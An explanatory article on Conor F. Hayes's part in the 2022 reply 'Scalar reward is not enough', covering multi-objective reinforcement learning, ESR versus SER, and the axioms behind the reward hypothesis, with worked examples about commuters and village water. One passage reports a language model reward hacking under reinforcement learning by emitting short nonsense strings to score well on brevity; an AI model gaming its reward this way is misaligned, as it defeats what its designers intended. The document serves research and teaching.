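# Conor F. Hayes and "Scalar reward is not enough", the reply to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton

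## What did "Reward is enough" claim, and what was Hayes's part in the reply?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Reward is enough*, four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed that the pursuit of reward could account for intelligence in animals, people and machines (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). Twelve researchers, including Conor F. Hayes, then a doctoral student in Galway, Ireland, replied the following year in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022). They kept the idea that intelligent agents maximise reward but rejected the assumption that the reward can be a single number.

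### The terms of the dispute

Hayes's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (2022), uses commuting as an opening example, in which driving to work is faster than public transport but costs more. A route-planning program that learns how to get a commuter to the office can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. At each step, the program observes the situation (the hour, the traffic, where the commuter is), picks an action such as "drive" or "wait for the bus", and receives a reward. If only speed counts, the reward can be minus one for every minute that passes. The program's policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and the return is the sum of the rewards over a whole journey. A 25-minute drive has a return of −25 and a 50-minute bus ride has a return of −50, so the program learns to recommend the car.

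Designers often make later rewards count for less by using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Because traffic varies, the same policy brings different returns on different days. The standard goal in reinforcement learning is therefore to find the policy with the highest average return, called the expected return.

So far the reward is a scalar, one number at each step. Now let money matter as well, and say that the drive costs €9 and the bus €3. A program that keeps the two concerns apart receives a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective, and the two returns become (−25, −9) and (−50, −3). Neither is better on both counts. To choose between them the program needs a utility function, which turns each list into one number expressing how much the commuter values it. A simple one is

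u = −minutes − w × euros,

where w is the number of minutes the commuter would give up to save a euro. At w = 2 the drive scores −43 and the bus −56, so the commuter should drive. At w = 6 the scores are −79 and −68, and the bus wins. The switch comes at about 4.2 minutes per euro.

Researchers call this merging of several rewards into one number scalarisation, and it is linear here because the number is a weighted sum. Many ordinary preferences are not linear. A commuter who must never arrive after nine, and otherwise wants the cheapest route, does not trade minutes for euros at a fixed rate. Hayes and most of the other eleven worked in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which studies agents that receive vector rewards.

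### One reward, many abilities

Silver and his co-authors proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent" in its environment. They were arguing against the habit of defining a separate problem for each mental ability. Researchers had treated language as a set of tasks such as parsing and sentiment analysis, perception as object recognition, and social intelligence as the search for an equilibrium among several players.

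The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose brain does nothing except minimise hunger. To do that well in a real wood, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. The reward doesn't specify any of these abilities, but the squirrel has them because it would go hungry more often without them. Even a crude goal calls for sophisticated behaviour, mainly because the environment is so complicated.

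Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities arise as by-products of pursuing some practical goal, without a reward designed for each one, and that the choice of goal may matter rather little. A squirrel that maximised its survival time or minimised its pain would also need to see, move and manipulate things. They distinguish this from the truism that anyone can produce a given behaviour by designing a reward for exactly that behaviour, for instance by rewarding a program each time it produces a grammatical sentence.

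"Reward is enough" leads with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective and technique, and had struggled to fit the parts together. AlphaZero had a single reward, which was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory. The problem of fitting the parts together did not arise, because every ability served the same goal. When applied to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, the same method produced different abilities suited to those games.

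Learning to play Go is a good example of abilities emerging from a simple reward, but it is a poor test of whether the reward can always be one number, because the rules of Go supply a single objective. Vamplew and colleagues concede that a task as constrained as a board game may have one clearly defined objective, but they doubt that the same holds for agents in less restricted surroundings.

The second half of *Reward is enough* turns from what intelligence is for to how one might build it. Silver and colleagues conjecture that an agent able to learn effectively by trial and error would develop general intelligence if placed in a rich enough environment. They suggest that powerful agents of this kind "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence", or AGI, meaning an AI able to achieve a wide variety of goals in different contexts, as people can. The conjecture applies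 only to "good" agents, meaning those that succeed at maximising reward, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has yet discovered. Silver and colleagues do not claim that such an agent would learn quickly.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis differs from Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which Hayes quotes from the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto. The older hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. It is a claim about what rewards can express. In their second footnote, Silver and colleagues warn readers not to confuse it with their own hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing "any one such goal".

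Someone could deny that every human purpose fits into one number and still believe that a squirrel driven by hunger, or a program rewarded only for winning, will become intelligent. They could also grant that every goal has a scalar reward but doubt that maximising it would ever produce language. This matters for judging the reply, because an argument that some preferences have no scalar reward challenges Sutton's hypothesis directly and the "reward is enough" hypothesis only indirectly. The main text of *Reward is enough* relies on the weaker statement that rewards can represent "a wide variety of goals", and leaves the claim about all goals to the footnote.

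### The reply and its history

The twelve authors argue that a scalar reward cannot account for everything that natural and artificial intelligence does, because intelligent agents must handle conflicting objectives, and that a model with vector rewards would be better. They also argue that even if maximising a scalar reward did lead to AGI, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would make it the wrong way to get there.

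The second thesis can hold even if the first is wrong, and its wording changed between preprint and publication. In the December 2021 preprint of *Scalar reward is not enough*, the abstract called the scalar approach to AGI "undesirable" (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021). *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* accepted the article on 2 July 2022 and published it online on 16 July. The abstract there describes scalar reward as "insufficient for the development of human-aligned artificial general intelligence", so the safety argument, like the rest, becomes a claim that scalar reward is not enough. The journal version also adds examples, including a self-driving car that must adapt to a steep rise in fuel prices and an animal whose eyesight fades with age, so that fleeing from a possible threat may become wiser than stopping to look more closely.

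A third version followed at AAMAS 2023, a conference on autonomous agents held in London from 29 May to 2 June. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) restated both theses in a three-page extended abstract, *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, but left out the journal article's review of individual abilities such as perception and language. Hasselt University's repository entry for the journal article showed 58 citations in Scopus on 28 April 2026 and 35 in Web of Science on 23 April 2026.

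Some early readers of the preprint suspected that it attacked a straw man, because the reward-is-enough hypothesis, as worded, does not contain the word "scalar", and Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton might have accepted vector rewards. Three of the reply's twelve authors, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, answered in a forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, which Hayes did not sign. They pointed to section 2.4 of *Reward is enough*, where the definition reads, "A reward is a special scalar observation". They also wrote that after they gave a presentation on multi-objective reinforcement learning in 2015, Sutton told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

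The remark is vivid but weak evidence, because it is one author's comment from six years before the paper, as his opponents remember it. Even without it, Section 2.4 shows that Vamplew and colleagues read the paper correctly. There, Silver and colleagues define reward as a scalar, which they think is sufficient because it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. Later in the paper, Silver and colleagues set multi-objective learning aside as a specialised formulation that does not usually generalise, in a passage that the reply quotes.

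Vamplew and colleagues admit in the post that *Reward is enough* does not spell out how a scalar would represent several objectives, and they infer a linear weighted sum from the phrase "weighted combinations". This reading is less secure, because the same sentence also claims that scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which are not linear in the return. An objection that works only against weighted sums would therefore leave part of the paper's position unanswered.

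The forum post is also clearer than the article about what divides the two camps. Both accept that an agent must eventually rank its options on a single scale to choose between them. They disagree about whether anything important is lost when the objectives are merged before the agent receives them. In conventional reinforcement learning, the designer merges them beforehand, so the commuter's program learns only from a blended score. In MORL, as Vamplew and colleagues describe it, the agent receives minutes and euros separately, along with a utility function, and merges them itself.

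### What Hayes contributed

"Scalar reward is not enough" has twelve authors, and Hayes is listed seventh. Peter Vamplew of Federation University Australia is the first and corresponding author. Hayes held a Hardiman Scholarship at the National University of Ireland Galway, now the University of Galway, and completed a thesis there in October 2022, supervised by Patrick Mannion, Enda Howley and Diederik Roijers. Mannion and Roijers also co-authored the paper.

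The article doesn't state who contributed what, so outsiders can't tell which arguments came from Hayes. The references offer some evidence of Hayes's influence. Vamplew and colleagues cite *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (2022), by Hayes, Roxana Rădulescu and colleagues, at least five times. They cite it at important points, including when they discuss the limitations of scalar rewards, claim that multi-objective methods can directly optimise any measure of utility, compare related techniques, and propose a cycle of human review for future AI systems. The guide is a 59-page introduction to the field, published in the same journal in April 2022. According to a note on its first page, Hayes and Rădulescu contributed equally.

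The reply draws on work that Hayes helped to lead, but Hayes did not necessarily write the passages that cite it. Nine of the reply's twelve authors, including Vamplew, are also among the guide's eighteen, and any of the nine could have added the citations.

The guide begins from a complaint about ordinary engineering practice. Suppose that a team wants a program to run a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The usual method is to put a large penalty on floods, a positive reward on power and a small penalty on every step in which farmers go short of water, then to train the program, look at what it does, adjust the numbers and train again until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues make five objections to this:

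- The search is half blind. The engineers see only the policies that their own guesses happen to produce, and a much better one may lie elsewhere.
- The people who set the numbers are in effect setting policy, though the decision belongs to a government or to the users of the water.
- The program cannot explain itself usefully. Asked why it broke a vase, a household robot with one blended score can report that swerving would have cost it 3.451 units of value. With separate scores it could report that swerving would have saved the vase and made a collision with the dog 0.5% more likely.
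- Some preferences do not fit an additive scalar reward at all.
- People change their minds, and a program trained on one blend then needs new training.

They support the first objection with two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that a controller should engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of its policies were better than the first study's. This is only one small engineering case, but it is relevant evidence for the objection because the original team had no way of knowing that it had missed better policies.

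The guide's remedy is the utility-based approach, which starts from what the user values and works back to the algorithm. In the thesis, Hayes sets it out in five steps. First, the designers collect whatever they can find out about the user's utility function. Second, they decide what sorts of policy are allowed, for example whether the agent may choose at random among actions. Third, they use this information to determine what counts as a solution, which is a single policy if the commuter's w is known and otherwise a set that contains a best policy for every value w might take. Fourth, they pick or design an algorithm that computes such a solution. Fifth, if the solution is a set, they give the user a way to choose from it.

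The main rival is what Hayes calls the axiomatic approach, whose followers always compute every Pareto-optimal policy. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on all objectives and better on at least one. Hayes objects that this approach wastes effort on policies the user would never want and may be infeasible in large problems.

Hayes's clearest solo statement on the dispute is also in the thesis, in a two-page note on scalar and vector rewards. Hayes grants that scalar rewards "are suitable for many problems", sets out the reply's arguments for vectors, calls the argument that scalar reward is the special case strong, and favours vector rewards. A footnote puts AGI out of scope. Hayes therefore endorses the reply's first claim, at least for practical decision problems, but takes no position in the thesis on the second. The thesis itself addresses the narrower question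 of how to plan when utility depends on the outcome of each single attempt rather than the average over many, as for a patient with one chance to choose a treatment.

### After Galway

By 2024 Hayes had moved to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and was writing again with Vamplew, Mannion, Roijers and others from the reply. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024), a short conference paper whose citation lists Hayes third, answers the complaint that multi-objective methods are "special cases". It describes a framework that allows any number of objectives and any utility function. With one objective and a utility function that returns its input unchanged, this framework reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning, which is therefore the special case.

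More interestingly, that paper keeps the utility function even when there is only one reward. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that can carry on as usual or assign most of its workforce to exploration and risk failing to deliver what it has promised customers. The reward is the quantity mined. The utility function multiplies that quantity by the price and, if the company breaks its contracts, subtracts the contractual penalty p plus an amount h for the damage to its reputation. Nobody knows h, so they propose learning a good policy for each of many values of h at once and letting the managers choose. A scalar reward does no harm in this example, provided it doesn't include the judgement of what the outcome is worth. The position has shifted slightly from the 2022 title, with less emphasis on the number of rewards and more on who decides their value, and when.

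Hayes's most recent work is on fine-tuning large language models, and it uses scalar rewards throughout. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), which has Hayes as one of three joint first authors, revived an old method for adjusting a model without computing gradients. In each round, the method creates 30 slightly altered versions of the model by adding random noise to all of its parameters. Each version attempts the task and gets a single score. The method then shifts the original model towards the alterations that scored above average and away from those that scored below. On a number puzzle called Countdown, a model with 3 billion parameters went from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, compared with 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning run.

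In that paper, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for the brevity of its answers. With little or no penalty for straying from the original model, reinforcement learning sometimes hacked the reward by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies did not, even with the same scalar reward and no such penalty. The suggested reason is that evolution strategies optimise the average score of many neighbouring models, so a trick that works for only a few of them adds little to the score. The result covers only one task and one model, but it bears on the older dispute because it suggests that misbehaviour under a scalar reward depends partly on how the agent pursues that reward.

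In August 2026 Hayes was first author of a sequel, *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), and gave Cognizant AI Lab in San Francisco as an affiliation. The paper compared reinforcement learning with evolution strategies on mathematics problems, measuring whether at least one of many sampled answers was right. Reinforcement learning improved models' first guesses but made the models narrower overall. On one set of olympiad-style problems, a model tuned by reinforcement learning solved 33 problems that the untuned model had got wrong, but failed 49 that it had got right. With evolution strategies, the figures were 56 and 15.

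Hayes and colleagues discuss a rival technique that treats the narrowing of a model's answers as a multi-objective problem and trains the model on a vector of rewards, and they cite the "Practical guide" for it. They note that the technique widens the range of answers but lowers first-guess accuracy, and that it is one of the remedies that add hard-to-tune settings. Their own method maximises one expected score. "Scalar reward is not enough", which Hayes and eleven others signed in 2022, is compatible with this choice. It allowed that a single objective may exist for Go, and the mathematics task is close to Go because a checker marks each answer right or wrong.

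## Can a single number express every goal?

Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that a designer can write any goal as a scalar reward. The first objection in "Scalar reward is not enough" is that some goals cannot be written this way. A small example is enough to test this objection.

A pump supplies two villages, East and West, and a program decides each day where the water goes. The vector reward counts the units that each village receives. Policy A sends all the water east and has a return of (10, 0). Policy B sends it all west and has a return of (0, 10). Policy C switches between the villages during the day, loses some water in the pipes, and has a return of (4, 4). C is Pareto-optimal among the three, because changing to A or B would leave one village with nothing.

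If the designer adds the two counts with weight w for East and 1 − w for West, A scores 10w, B scores 10(1 − w), and C scores 4 whatever the weight. The better of A and B always scores at least 5, so no weighted sum selects C. But a user who judges the day by the village that got less water has utility u = min(East, West), which is 0 for A and B and 4 for C.

The returns of the Pareto-optimal policies form a boundary called the Pareto front. Vamplew and colleagues point out in a footnote that no linear weighting favours a policy where this boundary bends inwards. C is in such a dip because it falls short of the straight line from A to B. In the thesis, Hayes illustrates the same limit with Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem in which a submarine must balance collecting treasure against using fuel. A weighted sum can find only some of the worthwhile compromises.

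### One day or many

When outcomes vary from day to day, the user can apply the utility function before or after averaging. The expected scalarised return (ESR) is the average of each day's utility, E[u(return)]. The scalarised expected return (SER) is the utility of the average return, u(E[return]). Policy D chooses between A and B each morning by a fair coin toss.

| Policy | Average return | ESR | SER |
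|---|---|---|---|
| A: all east | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B: all west | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| C: switch | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| D: coin toss | (5, 5) | 0 | 5 |

Under D, one village goes dry every day, so D scores 0 under ESR and C is better. Over many days each village averages 5 units, so D is better under SER. ESR fits if the villages have no tanks, because each day then counts by itself, while SER fits if they can store weeks of water, since only the average matters. Hayes draws the same contrast with a power station, which may face either a daily or a yearly limit on emissions.

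The coin toss also weakens the argument about weighted sums. If only averages matter and the program may choose at random, C is no longer Pareto-optimal, because D gives both villages more. The footnote's objection therefore applies mainly when the program may not randomise or when each day is judged separately. Even so, a weighted sum doesn't single out D. At equal weights, A, B and D all score 5, so tossing the coin scores no better than always sending water east.

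Hayes's main theoretical result concerns ESR when nobody yet knows the user's utility function. Most planning methods for that situation store each policy's average return and discard any policy whose average is Pareto-dominated. Here they would discard C, since (5, 5) beats (4, 4), and a user with no tanks would lose the best option. Hayes concluded that a planner under ESR must keep the whole distribution of returns.

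Hayes defined ESR dominance to compare distributions. One policy dominates another if, for every pair of levels, one for each village, it is no more likely to leave both villages at or below their levels, and for some pair it is less likely. C is certain to leave both villages with 5 units or less, which D never does, so C does not dominate D. D does not dominate C either, because it has a one-half chance of leaving West with nothing, which C never does. The planner therefore keeps both policies, and the user can choose between them.

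Hayes's proof of the guarantee for two objectives assumes that more water for one village never makes water for the other more valuable. The utility min(East, West) breaks this assumption, because water for East is worth nothing until West has some too. Under this utility, a policy with an even chance of (10, 10) and (0, 0) has an ESR of 5, while D's is 0. D still dominates that policy on the test above, so the planner would discard the policy that a user with this utility prefers. The thesis's later definitions refer to all increasing utility functions, which is more than the proof supports.

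### What a scalar can still do

A designer who knows the utility function can make C the best option with a scalar reward. The program receives nothing during the day and a single reward in the evening, equal to the smaller of the two villages' totals. A, B and D then get 0, and C gets 4. Maximising the expected reward is now the same as maximising ESR.

In their forum post, Vamplew and colleagues accept that this works but describe two drawbacks. The program gets feedback only once per episode, which makes learning slow, though they concede that this doesn't contradict the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The program must also remember the rewards so far. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) give an example that fits the villages well. In the morning, 4 units go to one of the two villages at random. In the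 afternoon, the program can send 4 units to either village. If it remembers the morning delivery, it supplies the dry village and scores 4 every day. If it observes only the time of day, it picks the wrong village half the time and averages 2.

The usual remedy is an augmented state, which adds the rewards collected so far to the program's description of its situation. A multi-objective agent with the same utility function generally needs one too.

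Evening payments cannot reproduce the SER ranking. Whatever scalar reward the designer chooses, and however much the agent remembers within the day, the expected reward of D is halfway between those of A and B, so D never scores above the better of them. But a user with tanks ranks D above both.

### Five axioms

The example shows two different failures, one that memory cures and one that it does not. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave the exact conditions for avoiding both. They treated a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries, where each lottery assigns probabilities to possible histories of what the agent observes and does. They then proved that a scalar Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest experience, can represent the preferences if and only if these satisfy five axioms:

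- Completeness: the user prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

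The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. In Bowling and colleagues' example of independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that yields an apple or chocolate to one that yields a banana or chocolate. The chocolate is equally likely either way, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

SER violates the independence axiom in the village example. A and B each have a utility of 0, so the axiom requires their half-and-half mixtures with B to tie as well. Mixing A with B gives the coin toss, which scores 5 under SER, but mixing B with itself just gives B, which scores 0. Under ESR, both mixtures score 0, as the axiom requires.

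Continuity requires that, at some odds, a gamble between an apple and chocolate be exactly as good as a banana. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a constraint can break both independence and continuity. Suppose the user wants as much water as possible to go east, provided that West averages at least 2 units. C is then better than A, which violates the condition. If each is mixed half and half with B, C's mixture averages 2 units east and 7 west, while A's averages 5 each way. Both mixtures meet the condition, but A's sends more water east, so the preference reverses, which breaks independence.

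The same goal has no break-even point. C is better than B, and B is better than A, but no mixture of C and A is exactly as good as B. If C's share is at least one half, the mixture sends East at least 4 units and is better than B. With any smaller share, it violates the condition and is worse than B.

In a related argument about animals, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) claims that having many drives is not enough to refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed function can merge the drives and the state can record the context. A constraint on averages is harder to express as a scalar reward. The only best policy under such a constraint may be random, such as foraging half the time, whereas a scalar reward always has a deterministic best policy.

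The user without tanks breaks the fifth axiom. On its own, an afternoon that supplies only East is as good as one that supplies only West, since each has a utility of 0. But if East gets water in the morning, the afternoon that supplies West is better by 4. No factor γ can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 4. The user still satisfies the other four axioms, and Bowling and colleagues describe a reward that works for such users. At each step, it equals the change in the utility of the whole history. The evening reward is a delayed version of this reward. The Markov reward fails in this case because it doesn't depend on earlier steps, not because it is a single number.

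Doina Precup and Satinder Singh, two of the four researchers who wrote "Reward is enough", had already helped to find such limits. Their paper with David Abel and others, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), appeared a month before the preprint of the reply. One of its counterexamples has two situations and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each situation. No Markov reward makes exactly those policies best. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom and report that later work by Abel and others removed the failure by adding information to the state. Silver and Sutton do not appear to have answered the reply directly.

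### When only a weighted sum will do

Skalse and Abate (2024) address multi-objective problems more directly in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They prove that if no weighted sum of the original rewards ranks all policies as a multi-objective goal does, then no other scalar Markov reward does either. They compare this result to John Harsanyi's theorem in economics, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on how a group's preferences relate to those of its members.

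The proof depends on two conditions. One is that the reward must rank every policy correctly. If only the best policy matters, the result no longer holds, because a designer can make any fixed, non-random policy optimal by rewarding its actions. Skalse and Abate call that case "rather trivial". They defend the stronger requirement because a learning program rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. This is reasonable for engineering, though a defender of Sutton's hypothesis could reply that a goal specifies what to aim for and need not rank every way of falling short.

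The other condition is that the goal depends only on expected returns. The theorem therefore covers SER but not ESR, which depends on how returns vary from one episode to the next. Under SER, no scalar Markov reward can express the goal of maximising the smaller of two expected returns unless the same one is smaller under every policy.

Skalse and Abate have a separate theorem about attitudes to risk, which resemble ESR. Someone may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The natural way to represent this preference is with a new reward whose return is a curved function of the old one, so that large gains count for less. They prove that no Markov reward can do this across all possible histories when the discount factor is at least 0.5. It can work in an environment where only one route leads to each situation, because the situation then records the past, but they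 object that the designer would have to know the environment in detail beforehand.

Silver and colleagues claim that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities. This is true if the reward may depend on the history, or if the state records the history, but not if the reward must be Markov and work in every environment.

Adding rewards does not remove every limit of this kind. Skalse and Abate also consider the instruction that an agent should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. A designer can write a suitable reward for one known environment by listing the situations from which return is possible, but no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in all environments. A list of such rewards would have the same problem, since each would still depend only on what happens and not on what the agent could do.

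### Lexicographic orderings and the general case

Vamplew and colleagues claim in the reply that a scalar cannot represent a lexicographic ordering, in which one objective has absolute priority and the next matters only in a tie. As stated, the claim is too strong, because a scalar can represent any such ordering over a finite set of options. If East comes first, the user ranks A above C and C above B, and scores of 3 for A, 2 for C and 1 for B represent that ranking. If all returns are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the score 100 × East + West reproduces the lexicographic ordering.

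The claim holds once gambles between policies are allowed. Let policy O leave the pump off, with the return (0, 0). The user prefers B to O, because both give East nothing but B gives West 10 units. Now consider a gamble that follows A with probability p and O otherwise. It gives East 10p units on average, so the user prefers it to B for any positive p, however small. But as p shrinks towards 0, the gamble's expected score approaches O's and must eventually fall below B's, so no scores can match the user's preferences. These preferences again violate continuity. In practice, giving East a large enough weight usually works, unless the program must choose correctly between extremely small probabilities.

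Multi-objective methods that rely on a utility function have the same problem, since that function also produces one number. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) suggest that an agent with such preferences compare the vectors directly instead.

"Scalar reward is not enough" also argues that scalar reward is a special case of vector reward, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. A 2022 proof by Miura supports this for Markov rewards by showing that vector rewards can express strictly more goals than scalar ones. Bowling and colleagues cite the proof and add that the extra goals all break at least one axiom.

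Vector rewards have less of an advantage if scalar rewards may depend on the history. A designer who knows the utility function can then turn any multi-objective problem under ESR into a scalar one. Vectors remain more general under SER, and when the user's utility function is still unknown.

A more general language can also be harder to compute with. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) points out that Markov rewards have been used in large part because they are convenient. They suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that follow it. Hayes notes in the thesis that non-linear utility functions disrupt this step, because the utility of a sum does not equal the sum of the utilities.

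A vector agent can prefer the worse action if it averages its returns before calculating utility, although according to the reply such agents "can directly optimise any desired measure of utility". Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested a common type of agent that stores the average vector return of each action. One action returned (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and the other always returned (8, −3, −3). The utility was twice the first number minus the product of the other two, so the first action always had a utility of 9 and the second 7. But the first action's average return, (7, −3, −3), has a utility of only 5. With learning rates of 0.7 or below, the agent ended up preferring the worse action in all but one of the trials. Keeping the objectives separate did not help, because averaging removed information the agent needed.

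### Are the awkward goals irrational?

A defender of scalar reward can accept all these theorems and still reject the goals. Bowling and colleagues argue roughly this way about human irrationality. They write that people often violate the axioms in what they do, but that expressing a goal is distinct from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. Their theorem applies to goals that someone can express rationally.

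For the villages with tanks, scalar reward can be defended without calling the user who prefers the coin toss confused. That user has judged outcomes by the day, when the season is what matters. If an episode lasts a season, alternating between A and B gives both villages plenty, and a single reward at the season's end expresses the goal. However, this makes feedback even sparser and requires a longer memory.

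This defence fails if there is only one delivery. Drawing lots may still seem fairer than giving the water to East, even though one village goes without either way. The defender can count the fairness of the draw as part of the outcome, but then the reward has to depend on how the program chose as well as on where the water went.

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the axioms themselves. Abel had co-written *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, and the later paper treats its theorem as a list of what a designer gives up by writing down a reward. They focus on completeness because some values, such as happiness and justice, may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, yet a Markov reward forces a comparison. They also note that the independence axiom excludes some common attitudes to risk, and recommend that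 researchers stay open to other ways of describing goals.

This is a better objection than saying scalars are too simple, because indifference and incomparability are different. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, a small bonus for one would settle the choice, but someone who finds them incomparable might still be torn. A vector reward lets the designer leave the comparison open, but only until the agent has to act, when a MORL agent must merge the objectives itself. If the values are incomparable, it is more faithful to compute several policies and let a person choose among them.

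### Rewards after deployment

Merging the objectives inside the agent has a practical drawback that researchers had overlooked until Vamplew and Foale described it in 2026. An ordinary scalar agent needs rewards only while it learns. Once its policy is fixed and its surroundings are stable, engineers can remove the equipment that measured the reward. A MORL agent with a non-linear utility function and an augmented state must keep receiving rewards, because its next action depends on the rewards it has collected so far.

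This is not a problem in a video game or online trading, where the rewards remain available, but it can be for robots. Vamplew and Foale cite robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids using thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers, which would be costly to install wherever the robots work. The problem doesn't arise for some agents, such as those in environments where nothing happens by chance or where all rewards arrive on the final step.

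Vamplew and Foale propose training a second model to predict the rewards from what the agent can still observe. Under ESR, a policy trained on the real rewards can do badly when given predicted ones. If the village program loses its water meters, the model can only predict the morning's average, (2, 2), and a policy trained with real readings will then supply the wrong village half the time. Suppose the program could instead have chosen a safe routine that reliably gives each village 3 units. The gamble beats this with meters, scoring 4, but averages only 2 without them. Vamplew and Foale therefore advise engineers who expect to lose access to the rewards to train the agent on the predicted ones from the start.

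Hayes and his co-authors present this as a difference between MORL and conventional reinforcement learning, but the meters are needed because the goal is non-linear. A scalar agent rewarded each evening based on the drier village's supply would need them too.

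## Does intelligence need more than one reward?

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that an agent might become intelligent by maximising a simple scalar reward, which could be true even if some goals have no scalar reward. Silver and colleagues apply it to seven abilities: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence. In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward can produce knowledge, learning and imitation, though several rewards might make these more efficient. They also accept that agents with one reward can develop a language, even one that builds complex messages out of simpler parts. They dispute that one reward is enough for perception, social intelligence, generalisation and the full human use of language, and they discuss general intelligence mainly as a matter of safety.

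### The contested abilities

Perception takes time and energy. An animal that turns its head to check for a predator uses both, but one that doesn't may be eaten. Vamplew and colleagues argue that this trade-off need not be linear and can change over a lifetime, as when eyesight fades. They say an agent with separate rewards for speed and accuracy would adapt more readily than one whose single reward fixes how much each counts.

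But a reward for survival doesn't set any such rate. Silver and colleagues had already listed the cost of gathering information among the things a reward-maximising agent must handle, and they count the agent's body as part of its environment. On their view, failing eyesight changes the environment but not the goal. An old squirrel may have to learn to flee sooner, but it can learn that from the same reward.

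In its discussion of social intelligence, "Scalar reward is not enough" cites a result from game theory that games with vector payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Every finite game with single-number payoffs has at least one if players may choose at random.

Suppose a thieving squirrel can raid a store of acorns or a store of hazelnuts, and the owner can guard only one of them. A raid on the unguarded store yields one unit, and a raid on the guarded store yields nothing. If the thief cares only about the total number of nuts, there is an equilibrium in which both choose a store by tossing a coin. Now let the thief's utility be the sum of the squares of its average hauls, so that it prefers a lot of one kind to some of each. If the owner still tosses a coin,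 always raiding the acorns brings the thief an average of half a unit of acorns, for a utility of 1/4. Choosing at random brings a quarter of a unit of each, for a utility of 1/8. Whatever the owner does, the thief does best by sticking to one store. But the owner would then guard that store and the thief would switch to the other, so there is no equilibrium.

This failure arises under SER, where utility applies to averages. Under ESR each outcome has a single utility, so an equilibrium exists. The result shows that games with vector rewards differ from games with scalar rewards, but it doesn't show that social intelligence needs vector rewards. Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment and don't equate social intelligence with finding an equilibrium. They note that an agent may do better than an equilibrium by exploiting its opponents' mistakes.

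Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent must weigh its main goals against the effect of its actions on opponents' later choices, and that partners with different needs must find a compromise acceptable to all. They make a similar argument about language, which people use to persuade, show emotion and strengthen relationships. A speaker may want to persuade a listener without losing their trust. They conclude that such sophisticated use of language is "far more likely" to come from several objectives.

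A single reward can still cover many of these conflicts, because the return includes later rewards. Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that eats only if it can negotiate for food and build long-term relationships that help it negotiate. If it loses others' trust, it gets fewer meals. The reply has a stronger case if people value trust for its own sake, but a program might learn to talk like a person without sharing human motives.

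### When fuel becomes dearer

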